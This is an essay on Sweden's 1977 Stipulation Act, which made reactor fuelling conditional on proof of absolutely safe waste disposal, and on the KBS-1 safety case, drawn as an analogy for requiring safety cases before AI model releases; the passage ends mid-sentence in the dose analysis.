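# Sweden's 1977 Stipulation Act: reactor fuelling conditional on proof of safe waste disposal, and what it teaches about AI releases

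## Nuclear waste and Swedish politics before the 1977 law

Sweden's Parliament passed the Stipulation Act (*Villkorslagen*, law 1977:140) in April 1977. The law grew out of a dispute over nuclear power in which waste had become the main argument. Under the Act, the owner of a new reactor could not load it with fuel without first showing an absolutely safe method and place for disposing of the radioactive waste. Loading the fuel, or fuelling, is the last major step before a finished reactor can start. The electricity companies responded with three technical reports, KBS-1, KBS-2 and KBS-3, and the government licensed six reactors based on two of them.

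### Spent fuel

All of Sweden's large commercial reactors run on uranium that contains 2 to 3 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 atom into lighter atoms, called fission products, the reaction releases heat and more neutrons. Some of these neutrons enter atoms of uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest of the fuel, and turn them into heavier elements, mainly plutonium. The operator replaces the fuel after three to five years. By then it consists of about 96 per cent uranium, 3 per cent fission products and 1 per cent plutonium, according to the Aka Committee's *Spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste* (1976), the English summary of a Swedish government inquiry.

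Most of the fission products are radioactive, and they decay at very different rates. A half-life is the time in which half of a substance's atoms decay, so about one thousandth of them remain after ten half-lives. The heat from spent fuel drops to a tenth within a day and to a hundredth within three months. After about ten years, two fission products, strontium-90 and caesium-137, emit most of the radiation. Their half-lives are 29 and 30 years, so they take about 300 years to fall to a thousandth. The heavier elements last far longer, with half-lives of 380,000 years for plutonium-242 and more than two million years for neptunium-237.

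The type of hazard also changes over time. Fresh spent fuel gives off penetrating radiation, so people near it need a shield of water, lead or concrete. Long-lived substances such as plutonium are harmful mainly when inhaled or swallowed. The main long-term concern is therefore that groundwater could carry them from a burial site to wells, soil and food.

### Reprocessing and direct disposal

In the early 1970s Swedish planners regarded spent fuel as a resource. A reprocessing plant dissolves it in boiling nitric acid and separates out the uranium and plutonium for use in new fuel. The Aka Committee estimated that reusing this material would cut the need for natural uranium by 30 to 35 per cent. The remaining liquid is high-level waste, which contains the fission products, some other heavy elements and about 0.5 per cent of the original plutonium. The plant solidifies this waste by drying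 it and melting it with glass-forming materials at 1,000 to 1,200°C. Reprocessing the fuel from one large reactor of 900 megawatts (MW) produces two to three cubic metres of this vitrified waste a year.

In direct disposal, the owner instead seals the spent fuel in canisters and buries it with the uranium and plutonium still inside. The energy in them is lost, but nobody holds separated plutonium, which can be used to make weapons.

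Neither reprocessing nor direct disposal was ready in 1976. Reprocessing had been done industrially for decades, but plants in Britain and France had trouble handling fuel from modern reactors. The only company selling reprocessing in Western Europe had temporarily stopped accepting more fuel. Among the Swedish reactor owners, only Oskarshamn's had a contract, which ran to 1980. The Committee wrote that nobody in the world had studied direct disposal in detail, though it expected that engineers could develop a method.

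### Barriers in deep rock and the safety case

The Committee's design for vitrified waste placed the glass in canisters of acid-proof steel, surrounded by clay, in granite or gneiss at least 200 metres deep (Daoud and Elam, 2012, *Identifying remaining socio-technical challenges at the national level*). Each layer is a barrier. Water must get through the rock, clay and steel before it reaches the glass, which dissolves slowly. Anything that dissolves must then travel back out through the clay and rock, which hold on to many of the substances while radioactive decay continues. The designer hopes that if one barrier fails, the others will still work. That is less likely when a single event can damage several barriers at once. For example, a movement in the rock might break a canister and also open a path for water.

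The Committee supported the design largely with evidence from nature. Sweden's bedrock had been stable for hundreds of millions of years, and erosion had removed less than five metres per million years. At Oklo in Gabon, a natural chain reaction in uranium ore about 1.8 billion years ago had produced about 1.5 tonnes of plutonium, which decayed without spreading. Geologists considered it highly probable that waste in such a repository would stay out of contact with groundwater for 100,000 years. But the Committee wrote that long-term safety depended "decisively" on the condition of the bedrock and on how well investigators could determine that condition.

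A fully worked-out argument of this type is called a safety case. It argues from evidence, step by step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The main claim might be that a repository will never expose anyone to more than a certain dose of radiation. Narrower claims support it, such as that the glass dissolves slowly or that the rock lets little water through, and each of these rests on evidence from laboratory tests, boreholes or calculations. A reviewer can challenge any step. The setting is part of the claim, so a case that assumes rock with few cracks fails if the actual site has many. No one can run a full trial of a repository, because it would have to last longer than any human institution has. The case has to rely instead on calculations and natural examples such as Oklo, and people can reasonably disagree about how far these make up for the lack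 of a trial.

### The Aka Committee and its critics

Until 1972 the parties in the Swedish Parliament broadly agreed on nuclear power, and waste hardly came up. A 1970 government inquiry expected foreign reprocessing plants to take the spent fuel and deal with what was left (Elam and Sundqvist, 2006, *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management*). The physicist Hannes Alfvén did much to end this agreement by arguing in public that there was no realistic way to keep the waste safe over the long term. He had sat on the committee that launched Swedish atomic research after the war and had won the Nobel Prize in 1970.

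The Centre Party, a former farmers' party that was becoming a green one, took up the argument. In November 1972 one of its members of Parliament, Birgitta Hambraeus, asked the minister of industry whether it was "morally defensible" to produce material that later generations would have to supervise indefinitely. On 28 December the government authorised an inquiry into high-level waste. Its members called it the Aka Committee, from the Swedish for spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste. All five parties in Parliament had seats on it. Its experts came from the geological survey, the radiation protection institute and other public bodies, and from the nuclear industry. They included the head of SKBF, the reactor owners' joint fuel company.

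In 1973 Parliament ruled out any decision on reactors beyond the eleven already in the programme until it had a fuller account of research and safety. That summer Alfvén addressed the Centre Party's congress in Luleå, and in the election that followed the party won 25 per cent of the vote, its best result ever. In 1975 Parliament nevertheless approved two more reactors, bringing the programme to thirteen.

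The Committee submitted its report on 19 May 1976. Its general conclusion was that existing technology offered "satisfactory possibilities" for managing spent fuel and waste. It recommended:

- a Swedish reprocessing plant with a capacity of 800 tonnes of uranium a year, ready by the beginning of the 1990s
- a central store for spent fuel, in operation by 1982 at the latest
- final storage of high-level waste in bedrock, after further geological work that would include drilling, test shafts and extensive study of groundwater
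- payment of all costs by the electricity companies, which the Committee put, very provisionally, at 0.5 öre (0.005 kronor) per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity.

The members agreed unanimously on the proposals, but not on what they meant for nuclear power. Einar Larsson of the Centre Party added a statement that the risks of handling high-level waste were still too high. Larsson thought the Committee should also have taken a position on whether the five reactors then running should continue to operate.

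The report met sharp criticism during the autumn. Anshelm's (2006) history of the public debate, *Från energiresurs till kvittblivningsproblem*, which the nuclear waste company SKB commissioned, describes an argument among geologists in the daily press. Nils Hast, a former professor of geophysics, wrote that water-bearing cracks and constant movement might make Swedish granite one of the worst places for the waste. Otto Brotzen, who had worked on the Committee's geological studies, replied that mining experience showed how pumps could keep a repository dry while it operated. This was true but did not answer Hast's objection, which concerned the thousands of years after the pumps stopped. Harald Agrell, an ice-age geologist, warned that the next ice age would fracture the rock. The mineralogist Bengt Lindqvist answered that Sweden still had plenty of rock with few cracks after four glaciations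 in the past million years, and that modern instruments could find it.

Only work at actual sites could settle whether Lindqvist was right, and that work had barely begun. The Committee had paid for a study of survey methods in one area of gneiss in northern Sweden and was asking for detailed investigations elsewhere to start at once. Its report made a fair case that a method of disposal was within reach, but it did not identify a place where the method would work. The safety regulator, the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), was hesitant about building reprocessing plants in Sweden and hinted that direct disposal might be safer.

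### The 1976 election and the bargain over Barsebäck 2

Both main candidates for prime minister used the Committee's report in their campaigns. Olof Palme, the Social Democratic incumbent, argued that a unanimous inquiry had shown the risks of waste storage to be manageable. In a television debate, Thorbjörn Fälldin, the leader of the Centre Party, leafed through the report and asked Palme where it said that anyone had tested the methods. The Centre Party promised to start no new reactors and to close the existing ones by 1985, according to *The Chernobyl plant*, a page in the state power company Vattenfall's own history. Fälldin also ruled out joining any government that started new reactors.

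The September election ended 44 years of Social Democratic government. Fälldin became prime minister in a coalition with the Liberals and the conservative Moderates. Both parties supported nuclear power, as did the Social Democrats in opposition, so most members of his government and of Parliament wanted the reactors to run.

One reactor, Barsebäck 2 on the south-western coast, was ready and waiting for fuel. The coalition announced a compromise in its first declaration, on 8 October 1976. The Centre Party agreed to let Barsebäck 2 start, on condition that its owner produced a reprocessing contract by 1 October 1977 or shut the reactor down again. In return, the other two parties agreed to a special law that would put much stricter conditions, including proof of safe disposal, on every later reactor.

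The coalition partners expected opposite results from this law. According to Anshelm, the Moderates and Liberals saw it as a way to speed up safety work along the lines the Aka Committee had already laid down. The Centre Party regarded it as a ban in practice, because it believed that nobody in the world could show a completely safe method. The party could not win a vote in Parliament against nuclear power, but it could hope that independent scientists would find the conditions impossible to meet. Daoud and Elam liken the law to a "trial of strength" between the two camps. The vague terms probably made the bargain possible, since each side expected the experts to agree with it. A question that had divided voters thus passed to geologists, engineers and lawyers.

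### Thirteen reactors, six of them running

When the law took effect, six reactors were operating, four were under construction and three were planned. In 1976 the Aka Committee gave the outputs and start dates listed below.

| Reactor | Net output (MW) | Start of commercial operation, actual or expected | Position in early 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskarshamn 1 | 450 | 1972 | Running |
| Oskarshamn 2 | 580 | 1974 | Running |
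| Ringhals 2 | 820 | 1975 | Running |
| Barsebäck 1 | 580 | 1975 | Running |
| Ringhals 1 | 760 | 1976 | Running |
| Barsebäck 2 | 580 | 1977 | Running |
| Ringhals 3 | 915 | 1977/78 | Nearly finished |
| Forsmark 1 | 900 | 1978 | Nearly finished |
| Ringhals 4 | 915 | 1979 | Under construction |
| Forsmark 2 | 900 | 1980 | Under construction |
| Oskarshamn 3 | 1,060 | 1982/83 | Planned |
| Forsmark 3 | 1,000 | 1982/83 | Planned |
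| Thirteenth unit, at Forsmark or Barsebäck | about 900 | No date | Planned |

Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 made the new law urgent. The owner of a finished reactor has already paid nearly all of its construction cost but earns nothing until it is fuelled. Ringhals 3 alone, at 70 per cent of full output, would produce about 5.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 7 per cent of the electricity Sweden used in 1975. Official forecasts had consumption doubling from 80 to 159 TWh by 1985, with nuclear power supplying about 40 per cent. If the government refused permission to fuel the reactors, the loss would fall largely on the state, because state-owned Vattenfall held the Ringhals plant and three quarters of the company building Forsmark. Milkas' *Historien om avvecklingen som inte blivit av* (2017), a timeline by an anti-nuclear campaign group, lists Ringhals 3 as finished in 1977 but not in operation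 until 1981. Part of that delay came from a later law that paused new reactors before a referendum.

There was still a good reason to require the proof before fuelling. A reactor that has never run contains no fission products, so a refusal at that point prevents its waste altogether. Once the reactor has run, the waste exists whatever anyone later concludes about disposal. But a refusal is also most expensive just before fuelling, and that expense put pressure on everyone who had to write, review or decide on the proof.

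The Swedish case therefore raises the question of whether requiring proof of safety before an activity starts leads to safety, or mainly to arguments good enough to get permission. A comparable rule for artificial intelligence would raise the same question. It would let a developer release a model, either through a hosted service or by publishing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), only after a reviewer had accepted a safety case.

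## What the Stipulation Act required and what "absolutely safe" meant

The Atomic Energy Act of 1956 already required a licence to build, own and run a reactor in Sweden. The Government could later add conditions to a licence for safety or wider public reasons. Before the Stipulation Act, its conditions covered construction and operation but not spent fuel, according to *Ansvarstagande i kärnbränslecykelns slutsteg*, a legal study funded by SKB (Cramér, Stendahl and Erhag, 2010).

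The Government could therefore have written a waste condition into the existing licences without a new law. Olof Johansson, the Centre Party energy minister who presented the bill (Prop. 1976/77:53), said the Government went to Parliament because the new conditions amounted to a "substantial restriction" of the owners' rights and because the question of spent fuel was new. A law also bound the coalition partners more firmly than a licence condition, which ministers can change without Parliament.

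The Act has five sections and came into force in May 1977. It created a fuelling permit (*laddningstillstånd*), which reactor owners needed in addition to the older approvals. *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants* (Johansson and Steen, 1978), a review of the Ringhals 3 application, notes that the reactor already had approval under the 1956 Act and the Radiation Protection Act of 1958. The Government only had to decide whether the owner had met the new conditions on waste.

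### The cut-off date of 8 October 1976

Section 1 limited the Act to reactors that had a licence under the 1956 Act but had received no fuel before 8 October 1976, the day the coalition announced its programme. Twelve reactors had licences and five were already running, so the Act covered seven. Six of these faced the full test in section 2: Ringhals 3 and 4, Forsmark 1, 2 and 3, and Oskarshamn 3. The seventh, Barsebäck 2, had its own section. The planned thirteenth reactor had neither a site nor a licence, so the Act did not apply to it.

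Section 2 used the same date slightly differently, applying if the owner had not asked SKI before 8 October for final approval to start the reactor. *Svensk kärnenergi* (Blomstrand 2005), a law student's thesis published by SKI, reports that Barsebäck 2 became ready for fuel while the three parties were still negotiating. The drafters probably used the two tests together to separate Barsebäck 2 from the other six reactors.

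The Council on Legislation, a group of senior judges who examine bills, discussed whether such a narrow law was general enough to count as proper legislation. The seven reactors were known in advance, and no others could be added. The cut-off also had no basis in the waste, since spent fuel from Ringhals 2 is as long-lived as that from Ringhals 3.

### Reprocessing or direct disposal

Section 2 let the Government permit fuelling only if the reactor's owner met one of two sets of conditions. An owner who chose reprocessing had to produce a contract that covered the reprocessing needed satisfactorily (*på ett betryggande sätt*), and to show how and where the resulting high-level waste could be put in absolutely safe final storage. An owner who chose direct disposal needed no contract but had to show the same for the spent fuel.

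For the reprocessing route, the Act required disposal to be absolutely safe but the reprocessing contract only to be satisfactory. It did not require the reprocessing plant to exist yet. The disposal requirement covered only the high-level waste and did not mention the separated plutonium, although plutonium was one of the main objections to reprocessing.

The Council on Legislation thought people might read the contract condition as a rule about fuel supply rather than safety. Olof Johansson replied that they must "of course" understand it in light of the Act's general purpose, which was safety. The wording stayed as it was.

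Under section 2, the owner had to show that safe storage *could* take place. The section did not require anyone to build the repository, or to use the method and place described in the application. KBS, the utilities' project, relied on this reading. Its *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979), a short summary of its first two reports, explains that its geological surveys were meant to establish whether Swedish bedrock could be used at all, not to find a site for a future repository. The Government similarly decided in 1978 that an applicant did not have to name a particular site.

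This was sensible, because the waste would not need a repository for decades and a binding choice in 1977 would have shut out better methods. But it also meant that an owner could pass the test with a repository design and a site that nobody planned to use.

Section 3 set easier terms for Barsebäck 2, as the comparison below shows.

| Route | Section 2: six reactors | Section 3: Barsebäck 2 |
|---|---|---|
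| Reprocessing | A satisfactory contract, and proof of how and where absolutely safe final storage of the high-level waste could take place | A satisfactory contract |
| No reprocessing | Proof of how and where absolutely safe final storage of the spent fuel could take place | Proof that handling of the spent fuel could be absolutely safe |

The owner of Barsebäck 2 produced the contract, and the Government granted the permit in December 1977. The owner therefore never had to show under the Act that anyone could dispose of the waste.

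In 1979 the Government returned to the matter under the older Atomic Energy Act. According to Cramér and colleagues, it let Barsebäck 2 run until 1990 and told its owner to apply again by 1989. The new application had to include a reprocessing contract, a study of final storage or some other method of disposal. This suggests that ordinary licence conditions could have served at least part of the Stipulation Act's purpose.

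### The Government's decision and the cost of a refusal

The Act gave the decision to the Government, meaning the ministers collectively. SKI prepared the cases and collected expert opinions, but it had no power under section 2 to grant or refuse a permit. Section 2 did not specify whether the ministers should decide as politicians or more like judges, and the coalition argued about this in 1978.

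The coalition was split over nuclear power, which made it hard for the ministers to agree. Blomstrand observes that they had to treat the issue as a technical, scientific and legal one to stay together. The Act thus gave the final say on a scientific question to the same ministers who had passed it to scientists because they could not agree.

Section 4 gave the owner a right to compensation if the Government refused a permit. The right covered losses on work done under the earlier licences before the Act came into force. The drafters of the 1956 law had considered and rejected a general rule of this kind, leaving compensation to special consideration in cases where going without it would be plainly unfair.

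The right was reasonable. The owners had relied on valid licences when they ordered their reactors, and nobody had told them that a permit would depend on a disposal method. Blomstrand judges that refusals would have been very expensive for the state. The cost would have varied considerably between reactors, since the right covered only steps taken before the Act. Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 were nearly finished by then, but work on Oskarshamn 3 and Forsmark 3 had hardly begun. Any money owners spent after May 1977 was presumably at their own risk.

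Section 4 also gave the Government a financial interest in its own decision, because the state would have to cover the private owners' losses if ministers judged the proof inadequate. The state already stood to lose from a refusal at Ringhals or Forsmark through Vattenfall. It is hard to know how much this influenced the ministers. They refused the first two applications in 1978 but left the owners free to apply again, and both reactors later received permits. The state never paid compensation under the Stipulation Act, although it did pay under the 1979 law that paused new reactors before the referendum.

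Section 5 made it a crime to break the Act, whether on purpose or through carelessness. The penalty was a fine or prison.

### What an applicant had to show

The bill set out how much evidence an owner had to provide, which the Act's five sections barely cover. It placed the burden of proof on the owner and left the state to examine the result. The owner had to offer "concrete solutions", and general plans and sketches would not be enough.

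According to KBS, an application had to contain detailed and comprehensive information so that others could evaluate the proposal's safety. It had to specify the form in which the owner would store the waste or spent fuel, the design of the storage facility and the means of transport. KBS therefore described its facilities and transport systems at length.

Under the bill, the owner should also take measures to ensure that no phase of the handling damaged the ecological system. The waste had to stay "separated from all life", and the owner had to show that the method protected against harmful effects. Johansson called these "very strong safety requirements".

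An applicant could meet the first set of demands by doing the engineering, and a reviewer could check a canister drawing or a ship plan for omissions. The second set concerned what would happen underground long after the reactor had closed, and details about the canister could not settle that on their own. A large, careful application could therefore meet all the bill's demands for concreteness and still leave the question of safety open.

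### The words *helt säker*

The Swedish phrase in section 2 is *en helt säker slutlig förvaring*. *Helt* means "completely" or "entirely", and KBS translated the phrase as "an absolutely safe final storage". The owner must have *visat* ("shown") this, and KBS translated that verb as "demonstrated".

The strong wording was deliberate. The Council on Legislation noticed that the draft had "completely safe" in section 2 but only "safe" elsewhere, and suggested "safe" in both places to avoid disputes over interpretation. The minister, Johansson, agreed that the difference could cause problems but insisted on "completely safe", and the word "completely" later caused much trouble.

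The Left Party Communists, who also opposed nuclear power, took the wording literally. Their leader, Werner, and other members argued in a motion that nobody could meet the requirement, especially since, according to the bill, the stored waste must never harm living things. They concluded that if the Government meant what it had written, it should close all the reactors immediately.

Parliament's industry committee said the phrase "absolutely safe" was "an adequate expression" of the very high level of safety that was evidently necessary. It added that the explanation in the bill showed that no "purely draconian application" of the requirement was intended.

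The committee cited the same explanation that the motion had used to argue the opposite, and both readings have some basis in it. "Separated from all life" sounds like a condition without exceptions. "Security against harmful effects" is looser, and most people would accept that a well-built bridge gives security against collapse even though bridges sometimes fall. The structure of the Act also favours the committee. Parliament would have had little reason to set out two routes to a permit, each with its own conditions, if it believed that nobody could complete either.

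The remark carried legal weight because Swedish lawyers use a law's preparatory works, such as the bill and the committee's report, to interpret its text. Blomstrand counts these among the traditional sources of law, along with statutes, court cases and legal scholarship. The committee could therefore soften the meaning of "completely safe" without changing the Act's wording.

However, the committee's answer ruled out only the most extreme reading. If a safety analysis found one chance in 10,000 that a well near the repository would ever deliver a harmful dose, a literal reader would refuse the permit, while a reader who followed the committee might grant it. But neither the Act nor the committee's remark showed whether one chance in a hundred was also acceptable.

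### What the Act left open

Section 2 sets no limit on the radiation dose a person might receive from a repository and no period over which the storage must remain safe. The choice of period changes the problem considerably. A durable canister might hold strontium-90 and caesium-137 until they had largely decayed, but plutonium-242 has barely begun to decay after 1,000 years, and about a sixth of it remains after a million.

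Later Swedish rules were more specific. Cramér and colleagues cite regulations that require a repository's safety analysis to cover as long as its barriers are needed, and at least 10,000 years. The regulations treat the first thousand years after closure separately from later periods.

The word "shown" was also ambiguous. It could mean proof beyond reasonable doubt or a well-supported argument that most experts would accept, and SKI's board divided over this in 1979. Without a stated dose limit or time period, reviewers could not easily decide how certain the evidence needed to be.

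The Act named no scientific body to settle such matters. The Government could ask as many experts as it liked, but section 2 had no rule for handling disagreement among them.

Some vagueness was defensible, because a fixed dose or time limit set in 1977 might soon have been out of date. The drafters of the 1956 Atomic Energy Act had avoided detailed rules for the same reason, expecting knowledge about nuclear technology to change. But the Stipulation Act applied this approach inconsistently. It was specific about methods, even though research on them was still moving quickly, and vague about the level of safety, where applicants and reviewers most needed guidance. The law that replaced it in 1984 dropped the two fixed routes and the word "completely".

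### A safety test, a ban or a compromise

There are three main accounts of what the Act was for. The official account is that the Act was a genuine safety test. Johansson wrote in the bill that there must be satisfactory guarantees and acceptable solutions for spent fuel, and the demand for concrete solutions fits this aim. The electricity companies also acted as if they could pass the test. They set up KBS in December 1976 in response to the bill, before Parliament had voted on it, and published the first report a year later. The refusals of 1978 show that the Government was willing to reject an application that did not satisfy it.

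This account does not easily explain why the Act required nothing of the owners of the five running reactors, and little more than a contract for Barsebäck 2. If nobody had shown a safe way to dispose of the waste, those five reactors were adding to the problem every day.

The Act was probably not a ban in disguise, though there is some evidence for that reading. According to Cramér and colleagues, opponents of nuclear power had seen it as a barrier to further expansion. The Centre Party's energy minister kept the word "completely" against the advice of the Council on Legislation, and the Left Party Communists thought the test impossible to pass. But the two parties that favoured nuclear power would hardly have accepted a law they understood as a ban, and the committee, in its remark about draconian application, told future readers not to treat it as one.

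The Government's spending supports the same conclusion. In the same parliamentary session, it proposed 152 million kronor for the company building Forsmark and for SKBF, the nuclear fuel company. Werner (1976), in *Motion 1976/77:24*, asked Parliament to reject the money and complained of a serious lack of consistency in energy policy. If the Government had expected its own law to stop the Forsmark reactors, it would have had little reason to keep paying for them. The compensation clause is weaker evidence. It shows that the drafters took the possibility of a refusal seriously, but a fair-minded author of a real test would have included it too.

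The third account, that the Act was a compromise to hold the coalition together, explains the most. It explains why the cut-off fell on the day of the coalition's declaration and why Barsebäck 2 got special treatment, neither of which has much to do with waste safety. It also explains why the Act used very strong words but set no measurable standard. Cramér and colleagues take this view and describe a law that gave both opponents and supporters of nuclear power grounds for hope.

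Although the Act was a compromise, it could still set a real test. Once it was in force, the coalition's private expectations had no legal standing. Its legal meaning depended on the text and the preparatory works, which described the purpose as safety. This mattered most for the Centre Party. Cramér and colleagues suggest that the detailed conditions were probably an attempt to reduce the room for political decisions. But the party had campaigned against nuclear power on much wider grounds, including accidents, sabotage and the spread of nuclear weapons. Section 2 did not cover most of these objections, so the party's ministers could not use them to refuse a permit.

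## The KBS-1 report and its argument for safety

PRAV, a state council created in November 1975, was responsible for waste research until December 1976, when the four companies that owned or were building reactors set up KBS. They finished KBS-1 in November 1977 and published it on 7 December.

### How the utilities organised KBS

KBS was an independent project within SKBF. Its seven board members came from the utilities, SKBF, the reactor manufacturer Asea-Atom, the nuclear research company Atomenergi and the project itself. Ingvar Wivstad, on loan from Vattenfall, managed the work. According to KBS's *Kärnbränslecykelns slutsteg* (1977), the general volume of the report, a central group of about 20 people ran the project, and about 450 others from consultancies, companies and university departments worked for it under contract. By November 1977 they had produced 56 technical reports.

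Later accounts often give larger figures because they include KBS-2. *Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* (Rydberg, 1981) counts 120 technical reports, 70 institutions and a cost of 15 million US dollars for KBS-1 and KBS-2 together. About 60 of the technical reports supported KBS-1. Rydberg also lists 450 experts for both reports, but KBS had already reached that number when it finished the first. The closest figure to a budget for KBS-1 is the 50 million kronor (about 10 million dollars) that the project manager received at the start, though some of it may have paid for early work on KBS-2.

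Jan Rydberg of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who worked on the project for both the industry and the government, gives two reasons for the hurry. The first is that each week of delay in starting the two finished reactors cost the utilities one to two million dollars. At that rate, KBS-1 and KBS-2 together cost about as much as 8 to 15 weeks of delay. The second is that the utilities wanted to show that the waste problem had a solution before most of the public decided that it had none.

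Rydberg explains that the one-year deadline left no time for basic research, so the managers based the design on known techniques and materials. This made the engineering easier to check, since much of it resembled work already done in mines and nuclear plants. It helped less with checking the long-term claims, because nobody had experience of how a buried canister behaves over a thousand years.

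### The standard KBS chose

The Act set no dose limit, so KBS had to find one. KBS pointed out that the bill linked safe storage to protection against radiation injury, which the Radiation Protection Act already covered. It concluded that high-level waste had to meet, in principle, the same requirements as any other activity involving radioactive material. It could then compare its results with existing limits, above all the one recommended by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose recommendations many countries follow.

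This reading was reasonable and gave reviewers something to measure, but it meant the applicants had chosen the standard for their own test. KBS listed the bill's demand that the waste stay "separated from all life" among the requirements, while its analysis allowed small amounts to reach drinking water eventually. The two are consistent only if the demand means keeping harmful amounts away from people.

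KBS also had to decide which waste the Act covered. It counted only the reprocessing liquid that is rich in fission products. Reprocessing also produces other long-lived waste containing small amounts of uranium and plutonium. KBS stated that this waste could go into a similar but simpler repository. The report did not cover how to prepare that waste or how the separated plutonium would be used. This narrow scope followed the wording of section 2 closely, but it meant that the safety claim applied to only part of what reprocessing produces.

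### From the reactor to the repository

In the KBS-1 design, spent fuel cools at the power station, spends about ten years in a central store, and then goes abroad for reprocessing, mainly to France. By November 1977 the utilities had reprocessing contracts for set amounts of fuel from four reactors: Oskarshamn 1 and 2, Barsebäck 2 and Ringhals 3. KBS described the foreign stages only in outline, because the authorities in those countries were responsible for judging their safety.

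The reprocessing plant melts the high-level waste into borosilicate glass and pours it into stainless steel cylinders 1.5 metres long and 40 centimetres across. According to KBS, each cylinder holds the waste from one tonne of fuel, which is 40 kilograms of radioactive material in 380 kilograms of glass. About 40 grams of the radioactive material is plutonium. Thirteen reactors running for 30 years would fill 9,000 cylinders, and the first would return to Sweden no earlier than 1990.

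The cylinders then spend at least 30 years in an air-cooled store under about 30 metres of rock, while their heat output falls by half, which makes burial easier. If all the fans failed, natural air circulation would still keep the glass cool enough to avoid damage. KBS based the store on one at Marcoule in France, which had operated for ten years without any detected release of radioactivity. The long wait also meant nobody would need the final repository before 2020, so engineers would have four decades to improve it.

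After storage, workers using remote-controlled equipment enclose each cylinder in 10 centimetres of lead and 6 millimetres of titanium. Both metals resist corrosion. The lead also blocks radiation that would otherwise split the surrounding groundwater into hydrogen and oxygen, and the oxygen could make the canister corrode faster.

The repository is a set of parallel tunnels about 500 metres underground, covering roughly one square kilometre. Workers lower each canister into a hole in a tunnel floor and pack the space around it with a mixture of 90 per cent quartz sand and 10 per cent bentonite, a natural clay. When the repository is full, the operator can monitor it for as long as people wish, then fill the tunnels and shafts with the same mixture and leave the site.

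### What KBS claimed for each barrier

The table below sets out what KBS expected of the main barriers and where it left room for error.

| Barrier | Claimed performance | Evidence | Margin or remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Loses 0.0003 mm a year in flowing water, or 1 mm in 3,000 years | Leaching tests | Water in the repository would hardly move, so the glass should dissolve more slowly |
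| Lead and titanium canister | At least 1,000 years for the titanium and 500 for the lead | Known corrosion resistance and estimates of pitting | KBS assumed 1,000 years in total |
| Sand and bentonite | Lets through no more water than the rock does, and slows most waste elements | Known properties of the clay, and trials of the filling method | Depends on filling every hole and tunnel properly |
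| Rock at 500 metres | Lets through 0.1 to 0.2 litres of water per square metre a year | Boreholes, flow calculations and dating of groundwater | Fracture zones carry much more water |

At a rate of 1 millimetre every 3,000 years, a solid glass cylinder 40 centimetres across would take about 600,000 years to dissolve from the outside. Cracked glass would dissolve sooner because water would touch more of its surface.

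KBS described 1,000 years as much less than the canister's probable lifetime. Its minimum estimates add up to 1,500 years, so the margin it could quantify was 500 years. All these figures are extrapolations, because no laboratory test can last that long.

Strontium-90 and caesium-137 make the waste most dangerous at first. A canister that lasts the assumed 1,000 years contains them for more than 33 half-lives, after which about one ten-billionth of the original amount remains. Neptunium-237 barely decays in that time, so the glass, clay and rock have to limit the doses from it.

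### The safety analysis

KBS first looked at accidents during handling. It judged the worst transport accident to be a collision at sea followed by a fire on the ship, and estimated that this would happen about once in 300,000 years. KBS said that little radioactivity would escape even then, because the glass is at a low temperature and its container is not under pressure, so nothing could suddenly drive out a large amount.

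The long-term analysis was harder. Once the repository is closed, only groundwater can carry the waste to the surface. KBS followed this route in five steps:

1. The canister fails after 1,000 years and groundwater reaches the glass.
2. The glass slowly dissolves and releases radioactive substances into the water.
3. The water carries them through the clay and along cracks in the rock.
4. Many of the substances stick to the clay and to the crack surfaces for a time, so they travel much more slowly than the water and partly decay on the way.
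5. The contaminated water mixes with a larger volume of clean groundwater and reaches people through a lake, a well or the Baltic Sea.

KBS used the area around Finnsjön, a lake near the Forsmark power station, as its main example for the third step. Groundwater there generally sinks beneath high ground and rises under lakes and valleys. KBS placed its imaginary repository under a water divide, the high ground between two drainage areas. Water would flow down through the tunnels and stay below 500 metres until it reached the lake or valley. Groundwater dating suggested that this journey could take several thousand years.

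The fourth step, retardation, accounts for most of the delay. If a substance spends 499 years attached to rock for every year it moves with the water, it travels 500 times more slowly than the water. A journey that takes the water 400 years then takes the substance 200,000 years. These are round numbers for illustration, and each element has its own rate.

For the last step, KBS calculated doses for people exposed through the lake Finnsjön, a deep-drilled well near the repository, and the Baltic. The calculated doses were highest for people who drank from the well, probably because a well has far less water to dilute the radioactive material than a lake or sea.

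### The result in modern units

KBS calculated that the dose to people using the well would peak at 13 millirem a year, about 200,000 years after burial. In modern units that is 0.13 millisieverts (mSv) a year, since 1 mSv equals 100 millirem. The next table compares this dose with the other doses and limits in the report.

| Dose or limit | Millirem a year | mSv a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dose KBS thought likely for well users | about 0.13 | about 0.0013 |
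| Design target for people living near a Swedish nuclear power station | 10 | 0.1 |
| Highest calculated dose for well users | 13 | 0.13 |
| Level at which Swedish authorities might restrict a power station | 50 | 0.5 |
| Natural radiation in Sweden | 70–140 | 0.7–1.4 |
| ICRP limit for members of the public | 500 | 5 |

KBS described 13 millirem as about a tenth of natural radiation and a fortieth of the ICRP limit. The first comparison is right for the more radioactive parts of Sweden, but where natural radiation is lowest, the repository would add nearly a fifth to it. The dose would still be small, and KBS noted that natural radium in Swedish drinking water often gives people considerably more.

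The result, 13 millirem, was slightly above the 10 millirem design target for nuclear power stations. The comparison is not quite fair to KBS, because the target applied to the dose engineers expected, while KBS based its figure on deliberately unfavourable assumptions. KBS thought the real dose would probably be about a hundredth as large, but acknowledged that confirming this would take further studies.

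Some radioactivity would arrive much earlier, because substances that do not stick to the rock travel as fast as the water. Under some of KBS's assumptions, they could reach the surface after a few hundred years. This is presumably counted from when the canister fails, since the analysis gave it a life of 1,000 years. According to KBS, these early doses would be considerably lower than 13 millirem.

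KBS concluded that the design met the Act's demand for absolutely safe final storage. The actual dose could be 38 times the calculated dose and still fall within the ICRP limit. Whether that margin was enough depended on how wrong the inputs might be.

### The inputs that mattered most

The steps of the analysis multiply together, and a simplified formula shows how:

*yearly dose = (amount released each year × fraction that survives the journey ÷ volume of water it mixes with) × water drunk × dose per unit swallowed*

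The surviving fraction depends on the length of the journey compared with the half-life:

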